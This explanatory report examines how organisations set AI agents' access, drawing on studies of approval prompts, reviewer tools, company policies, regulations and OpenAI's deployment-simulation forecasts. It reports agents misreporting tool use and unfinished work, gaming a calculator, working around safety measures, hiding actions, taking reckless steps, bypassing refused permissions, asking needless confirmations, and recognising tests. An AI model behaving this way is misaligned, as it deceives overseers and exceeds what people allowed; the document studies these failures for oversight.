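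Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks with a risk of harm, and on 102 tasks in which an apparently harmless tool deleted or overwrote important files. Each of the 102 also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In the fairest comparison with auto mode, Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, while the agent and reviewing model stayed the same. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the 102. Both reviewers ran on an OpenAI model, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

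Stricter judgement did not make up for the lack of an effects report. In Wu and colleagues' own harness, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins and harm fell to 7.8%. Asking the model to predict the effects instead reduced harm to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because the predictions left the command's effects uncertain.

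The check also has to come before the damage. Another system in the same comparison showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and let it undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks with a hidden danger, and undoing a change can't take back a password that has already left the computer.

For the same reason, Caper can't take back an email or a payment. The retailer could instead run a proposed refund against a copy of the payment system and show the reviewer the result, such as "pays $900 to a card that wasn't used for this order". This would address the complaint that prompts display commands without their effects. Caper's reviewer was a model, though, so the results don't show how much such a report would help a person. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know how Caper works. A malicious tool could detect the trial run or delay its damage until the trial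 is over.

### Which actions deserve a person's attention

People are poor at catching rare dangers in a long series of routine requests, so an organisation should first reduce the number of requests. Letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The paper also notes that choosing "always allow" for a command reduces prompts but gives the agent more freedom each time.

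*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action against blocking rules, then against rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending only the remaining actions to a person. Yan's results are another reason to use blocking rules when the answer is already known. If the retailer never wants its agent to delete a customer's history, each approval request only gives the reviewer a chance to allow the deletion by mistake.

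Human review is most useful when an action is hard to undo, harmful if wrong, and rare enough to examine properly. The reviewer should also know something the software doesn't, such as what a vague request meant or whether a colleague still needs a particular job. Anthropic similarly advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though the testers in its study performed poorly. That advice is consistent with the result if reviewing a few important changes is a different task from clicking through hundreds of prompts, but the study didn't test that kind of careful review.

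At the retailer, the agent could read the current customer's order and pay small refunds automatically, with the payment system enforcing the limit. If 20 refunds a month exceed $500, staff would approve about one each working day. The approval screen should show the original price, any earlier refunds and where the money will go, so staff can check the payment without relying on the agent's explanation. An automated reviewer could check the coding agent's routine requests to leave its sandbox.

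## How organisations decide on access in practice

An organisation could base an agent's access on its test results, the harm an action could do, past experience with the tool, or the supplier's reputation. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the type of action matters most. People then supervise an agent less as they get used to it, partly because it has worked well and partly because checking is tedious. Formal tests clearly influence decisions at some large organisations and at least one AI developer, but they rarely determine access on their own.

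### What practitioners allow and refuse

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| **More willing to grant a request if** | |
| it only reads | 98.1% |
| the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
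| the access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| they trust the tool or vendor from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| safeguards limit risky actions | 55.1% |
| **Less willing to grant a request if** | |
| it deletes files | 69.2% |
| it doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| **Would never grant** | |
| access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| root access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% |
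| permission to delete | 23.4% |

More respondents chose limits on the agent's access than trust in the tool or its vendor. The 57.0% figure for trust also combines trust in the tool with trust in the vendor. A developer who has used an agent for a year has some evidence about it, while one who recognises the vendor's name has much less.

None of these reasons is a test result. Salerno and colleagues built the survey's options from the interviews, so this suggests that formal tests weren't prominent in the interviewees' thinking, but it doesn't show that respondents would ignore a good test. The interviewees talked more about whether a request made sense for the task and whether they could undo the action.

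Refusing an agent access to data also protects the data only if the agent has to ask for access. Codex can read files almost anywhere on a computer by default, so it may already have access to sensitive data that a developer would never agree to share. Respondents seemed aware of such gaps. Although 73.0% of the full sample felt they understood what their agents did, 62.6% doubted whether the agents were doing what they claimed.

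People also relax their own rules for convenience. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of the code the agent produced. Another complained that clicking every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real figures may be worse, because people tend to overstate how careful they are, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they were shown.

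The respondents were volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The ranking of reasons is more useful than the exact figures.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because people also approve requests when they are tired or short of time. This is a problem for any trust score that uses approval records. In AWS's scheme, for example, frequent rejections cap an agent's safety score, so a reviewer who starts approving requests without reading them could raise the cap even if the agent has not improved.

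Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Suppose the retailer's staff reject a $900 refund and the agent issues $900 in store credit instead. If the staff meant to refuse any compensation, they needed a way to rule out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools provide one.

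### Trust that grows with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions by how much experience each user had. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

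This is plausible, but the rise in automatic approval could have other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may always have wanted more automation and only later found the setting. The most experienced users also used it unusually often. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted agents more from the start, and people who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

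The interruptions are weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Interrupting works only if the person notices the problem in time. Stopping the refund agent after it has paid a fraudster prevents further payments but doesn't recover the money already sent.

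Some evidence suggests that greater trust was justified. Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, a model judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can take overeager actions and still complete a task.

The longest turns for which people let the agent work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. If users had mainly been responding to each new model's test results, we might expect jumps when models came out. The steady rise fits better with growing familiarity, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, although the mix of users was also changing.

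Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks grow longer, so people are less involved in work that is harder to check.

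Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and only 0.8% of all calls appeared to be irreversible. Developers can run code to see whether it works, and can usually restore the old version if it doesn't. The retailer has no equally quick way to check whether a customer's story is true. How much people have come to trust agents with code may therefore be a poor guide to how much to trust them with payments.

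### How companies set their rules

Individual developers often decide one request at a time, but a company can set rules for everyone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes several companies' accounts of their own rules. Companies volunteering such accounts have reason to present themselves well, so the accounts are better evidence of how companies design their rules than of how well the rules work.

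Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT help desk software with an agent. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

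All three questions are about the ticket, so an agent with excellent test results would start with the same access as a mediocre one. Dayos may allow some automation in the top tier once it has validated new safeguards in real environments.

The method depends on rating actions correctly. Dayos puts requests for access in the lowest tier because staff can reverse them. But cancelling an employee's access to payroll files doesn't erase what the employee has already read. The agent also asks the user to confirm its proposed solution. This is a good check on a password reset but a poor one on an access request, because the user wants the request granted. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, by which time a leak may have happened.

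Two companies in regulated industries also start from what the agent will do. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents read a customer's financial documents and draft a memo on the source of the customer's wealth. They can't start work on their own or make decisions, and a person must validate the memo. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels by factors such as their permissions, the data they use and how closely people oversee them. The lowest levels get a quick review, and the highest go through an architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD therefore decides how much to test an agent based on the access it needs, rather than deciding its access based on test results.

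Terminal 3, a data privacy company, authorises its payroll agent for one month at a time. Before each payroll run, the human resources director issues a digital credential listing the records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and keeps salaries and bank details from the agent. The retailer could give its refund agent a fixed daily budget, which would cap the loss from repeated mistakes.

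Tests played a larger part at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. Before rolling out coding agents, it tested them for common failures and attacks and added controls. This testing helped justify a first release to its own employees only, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its new controls against attacks. It is now using its experience with this limited group to extend access to other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

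Companies can also test whether their access restrictions work. The consultancy Knovel checked whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal data that a user wasn't allowed to see. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions. For example, they used a property employee's account to ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The retailer could do the same by logging in as one customer and trying to get another's address. A failure would show that the data controls need fixing, however well the agent did in other tests.

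### Reviews before AI developers use their own models

AI developers have to decide on access before anyone else, because their employees use new models before release. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report describes the danger as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research.

Anthropic added an alignment assessment before deploying Claude Mythos Preview internally. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), employees couldn't use the model in agentic tools during a 24-hour testing window. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own.

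The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when employees used the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that long tasks on connected systems, the kind Anthropic was most worried about, were hard to test under pressure. Rare failures are also hard to find, since catching one that occurs once in 1,000 sessions takes about 3,000 sessions. If each session lasts several hours, testers would have to run hundreds at once to finish in a day.

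After the review, Anthropic's employees extended the model's access much as ordinary users do. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* reports that the model was so reliable that they often gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. It rarely failed, but when it did, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it occasionally seemed to hide what they had done. Nearly all the severe incidents involved those earlier versions. The final model was much better, but Anthropic didn't consider the problem completely solved.

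Employees' good experience was therefore evidence of how the model usually behaved, but a poor guide to its worst behaviour. Giving a model more access because it usually works well also increases the damage it can do when it fails. The short review was still worthwhile because it could have caught an obvious problem before employees gave the model powerful tools. Its result was a better reason for a monitored trial than for unrestricted use.

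Anthropic reports that monitoring also caught rare cases of a later model, Mythos 5.1, working around safety measures during internal use. In tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. For a coding agent that only trusted employees can instruct, the improvement on constraints may matter more. Accepting unverified claims could be a serious problem for the refund agent, because any customer can claim that a manager has approved a refund.

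OpenAI's limits on its own employees' use of Codex, by contrast, are fixed in advance. A company can use both methods by reviewing a new model's behaviour before its first use and keeping fixed limits in place regardless of the result.

### Official guidance and binding rules

Government guidance on agents recommends both behavioural tests and access limits, while some finance and health care rules that predate AI agents focus on limits. The table compares guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and IMDA with two binding US rules. The Market Access Rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, and the minimum necessary standard covers health records under the privacy law HIPAA.

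| Guidance or rule | Behavioural tests of the agent | Access limits | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommended | Recommended | No pass mark |
| IMDA | Recommended | Recommended | No pass mark; the organisation decides what risk it can accept |
| Market Access Rule | Not its focus | Required | Credit or capital limits that the broker sets |
| HIPAA minimum necessary standard | Not required | Required, with exceptions | What the purpose reasonably requires |

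The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, and using trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally. But they warn that existing tests may give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these problems can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A 95% pass rate on one test could mean something very different on another, so there is good reason not to set a universal pass mark.

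They are firmer about limits. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent approved for low-risk tasks shouldn't be able to move on to riskier ones by itself. An organisation that promotes agents automatically when their scores rise, as AWS's scheme can, should therefore have a person set the highest tier an agent can reach.

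The Australian Signals Directorate has since applied the same advice more widely. In July, it told organisations using agents for cyber defence to expand the agents' autonomy gradually, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. In August, it extended its low-risk rule to individuals (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

IMDA's framework, updated in June 2026, is more specific about what to test. IMDA says organisations should check whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policy, asks for approval when required, calls the right tools with the right inputs and copes with errors. They should repeat the tests and consider a full review when the model changes. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces over instructions to the model. It also says an agent generally shouldn't have more access than the person who authorises it.

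IMDA recommends checking the reviewers as well, by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is as ambiguous as the low correction rate in Weber and Taneja's scheme, so the retailer would also need to examine a sample of approved refunds.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that such rules would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It would rather regulators focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its objection. The official guidance mostly avoids the problem by recommending approval only at important points.

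The Market Access Rule deals with financial harm in a similar way. Brokers must set credit and capital limits in advance and have controls that block any order exceeding them, whether a person or a program created it. A trading agent with a perfect test record would face the same check on its next order. Brokers must review these controls regularly, but they can't drop them because a trader has behaved well.

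HIPAA requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to use or disclose only the health information needed for the purpose, with exceptions that include disclosures to a clinician for treatment. A billing agent might need a patient's insurance details and a list of procedures, but not the notes from a therapy session. Giving the agent those notes would give it more information than its job required, even if it had never leaked anything in tests.

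## Whether tests before release predict failures in production

Anyone who sets an agent's access from its test results assumes that the agent will behave in production roughly as it did in tests. OpenAI has checked this assumption for its chatbots by forecasting failure rates and comparing them with the actual rates. The forecasts were usually close but occasionally far off. There is much less evidence about agents that use tools, and almost none about trust scores.

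### Four kinds of prediction

Test results could support four kinds of prediction. They could show the retailer which of two agents is safer, or whether an update will make wrong refunds more common. They could also estimate the rate of a failure, such as three wrong refunds in every 1,000, or the chance of a rare disaster, such as the agent emptying the refund account.

Access decisions depend mainly on the failure rate. Knowing which model is safer helps the retailer choose a supplier, but even the safer model might make too many wrong payments to work alone. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a month and each wrong one costs $50, a failure rate of 0.3% costs $150 a month and a rate of 6% costs $3,000. Predicting whether failures will rise or fall is most useful after an update, because an expected rise can justify more supervision before anyone knows the new rate. The chance of a disaster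 matters most when setting the agent's maximum access, since one failure could cost more than years of routine mistakes.

A test can correctly identify the safer of two models without accurately predicting how often either will fail in ordinary work. Deliberately difficult test cases, for example, might greatly overstate both models' failure rates.

### Ranking agents

The ranking of agents by safety often changes from one safety test to another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. These were AgentHarm, which gives agents malicious tasks; InjecAgent, which measures how well an agent resists planted instructions; and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work.

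The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm (0.89 out of 1) but one of the worst on InjecAgent (0.32). On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a crime as safe, so a model may score well partly because it isn't capable enough to succeed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison of how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, and could easily be due to chance.

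The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so these results don't mean that any of them is wrong. The retailer therefore can't choose a model by its "safety score" without knowing what the score covers. InjecAgent is more relevant than AgentHarm to a refund agent that reads strangers' messages.

Comparisons of a few models can also be misleading. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found that those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they compared the benchmarks with behaviour in other tests, the strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks (0.72), but both measure compliance with harmful requests. None of their comparisons used data on harm in live deployments.

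An agent's score may vary even between runs of the same benchmark. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 tasks, five times each. Depending on the configuration, the score moved between score bands on 18% to 46% of tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as a separate part of reliability, alongside robustness to changed conditions, well-calibrated confidence and limits on how severe failures can be.

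### How deployment simulation works

The best evidence on directions and rates comes from deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past real conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
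2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies it flags. The share flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The retailer could do the same with its old support tickets. Suppose a customer asked about a late parcel, then demanded a refund in a third message. The retailer would keep the conversation through that message and have the new model answer it. If the model wrongly promised a refund in 12 of 10,000 replayed tickets, the retailer would forecast a 0.12% rate of this error in production.

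The final step is unusual. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026), developers rarely check benchmarks against what happens in deployment. OpenAI measures the same failures before and after release, so it can find out how wrong its forecasts were.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They removed identifying information and left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from Codex and from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. The main results therefore cover chat rather than agents like the retailer's.

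### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes in how often a failure occurred. Williams and colleagues compared it with an older method that uses challenging prompts, real messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common and both methods covered it, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%. Across all tracked categories, including those the older method didn't cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of such changes.

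The comparison between the two methods rests on only 13 changes. The simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts got seven. The simulation was right on all five changes where the methods differed. Three of those five were changes in extremist content, which the challenging prompts had not produced from any of the models, so they gave no prediction of its direction. When small changes are included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts on 16.

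Forecast failure rates also correlated with actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of failure type and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the actual rate would typically be about 15 or about 7.

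But a high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some failures are over 100 times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

In the formal comparison, the simulation was more accurate than this "same rate as last time" forecast for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. OpenAI emphasises the large changes because they matter most for a release decision. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on failures whose rates changed a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be.

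The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
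| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

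To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own earlier conversations with users. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. The simulation explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. The next forecasts may therefore be better, but the paper includes no test of that.

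Only some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before release. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation after release and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before looking at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did, but only narrowly (p = 0.047), and the team doesn't treat this result as confirmatory. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative.

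The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success so far, and only in hindsight. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release.

For an access decision, an occasional large forecasting error matters more than the typical one. Suppose the retailer forecasts that its agent will make one wrong refund in every 2,000, or one every two months. A true rate 1.5 times higher would change little, but one 21 times higher would mean about ten wrong refunds a month. The retailer could start with a low payment limit and raise it once the error rate in production matches the forecast.

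Even an accurate forecast can go out of date. The rate of the typical failure varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of this variation. OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5 and similarly warned that users' conversations change over time.

### Models that recognise a test

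A test may also mislead because the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking could earn access it shouldn't have.

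Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They had another model search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also checked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

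| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labelled it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model stated that it was being tested for alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. The detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. This is expected, since everything before the model's reply came from a real conversation.

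The detector's results show that traditional tests are easy to recognise, but not that models behave differently in them. The detector saw the whole transcript and had been asked to classify it, whereas a model may never consider during a task whether it is being tested. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A model could notice these signs and still behave as it would with a real user.

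The other two measures are more worrying because they come from the model's own reasoning during the task. In alignment tests, the monitors also judged more often that this reasoning had affected the model's decisions. But these judgements are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, not a comparison of behaviour. The researchers measured awareness but did not vary it, and the tests differed from real conversations in many other ways, including how tempting it was to misbehave.

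To find out whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers would have to keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test. The retailer could run each ticket in two versions, one from "Test Customer 001" and one from a customer with an ordinary name and order history. If the agent oversteps in 15% of the realistic tickets and 10% of the obvious tests, the retailer would need about 700 tickets in each version to detect the difference reliably.

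An agent might also take more risks in a test than in production because it believes nobody can get hurt. The Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests had been told they were in a simulation. Testers therefore can't assume that the failure rate in production is always higher than the measured one.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem but can't replace stress tests. If no order record has ever contained a supervisor's login, replaying old tickets won't show whether the agent would use one. Testers have to invent that situation, and it may be unusual enough to look like a test to the agent.

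### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files and websites it used may have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI instead had a language model play the part of the tools. The researchers took roughly 120,000 coding runs in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, and replayed them to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. They gave the simulating model four aids:

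- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including any temporary failure.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy and return the actual output.
- **Past tool calls and responses.** These show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

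To test the realism, they showed another model a real run and a simulated run with the same beginning and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

Realistic simulated runs don't guarantee accurate forecasts. The failures that matter are rare, so a simulation can get them all wrong and still look real. Suppose one real run in 200 contains an odd tool error that causes the agent to delete files, and the simulator never produces that error. A judge that recognised every such run as real, and guessed on the rest, would still mistake the simulated run for the real one 49.75% of the time. That is almost the 50% expected from guessing alone, yet the simulation would forecast no deletions.

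A better check is to compare the simulation's failure rates with known ones. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs in simulation with the same model, the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. But this is an easy case, because the same model is likely to make many of the same tool calls, and the simulator can copy the recorded answers. A new model may make different calls, for which the recorded answers are less useful.

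OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of its coding work. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary compares this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after employees began using it. Such a comparison has been published for chat but not for agents, so the method's accuracy for agents is unknown.

The retailer has some advantages in trying this, because its refund agent uses only a few tools and a copy of the order database can return exact answers. But as in shadow mode, the retailer has no record of how a customer would have replied to a different question.

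### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with public ones. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a 2023 and 2024 collection from people who agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still informative. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

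*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The predicted and actual rankings of the models on each failure had an average correlation of 0.57.

The forecasts were much less accurate for the six categories of failure connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The average error was about 37 times larger for these categories than for the others, though a few extreme misses probably account for much of that average. The forecasts were weaker here because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, and the collection contains little work with tools. Public chats may therefore be a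 poor basis for forecasting an agent's failures, even if they are good enough for a simple chatbot.

Using WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of these models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when much is at stake, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. The second explanation would make Petri's overall score less useful for deciding whether to trust an agent with something dangerous.

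### Failures too rare to observe

OpenAI says its simulation can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The retailer has far less data, with 1,000 refunds a month, so replaying a year of tickets without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 0.025%.

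Researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same message differently each time. A message that gets a safe answer in one test may get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts. They estimate this probability, p, for every message in a small test and convert it to a score:

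score = −ln(−ln p)

They then fit a straight line to the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of messages, and extend the line to a much larger number of messages. This assumes that ln p for the worst message shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in messages.

Suppose the worst of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is that chance, the size of ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in messages, the worst of 10,000 would cause a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A model that never failed in testing could therefore fail quite easily on some message in live use.

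Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with making dangerous substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Forecasts this accurate are useful as a warning but too imprecise to set a payment limit. They also tested whether models would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but only with multiple-choice questions. A model may act differently with real tools than its answers suggest.

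The method also assumes that live messages resemble those in the test. Fraudsters would break this assumption by searching for wording that works. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewording a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. Phi-4, a small model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of answering a reworded version.

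Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate such probabilities. They alter a copy of the model to make it unsafe, collect its answers, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = (chance that the real model gives this answer) / (chance that the unsafe copy gives it)

The average of the weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the real model gives a harmful answer. For example, if 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe copy are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers in 500 attempts. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

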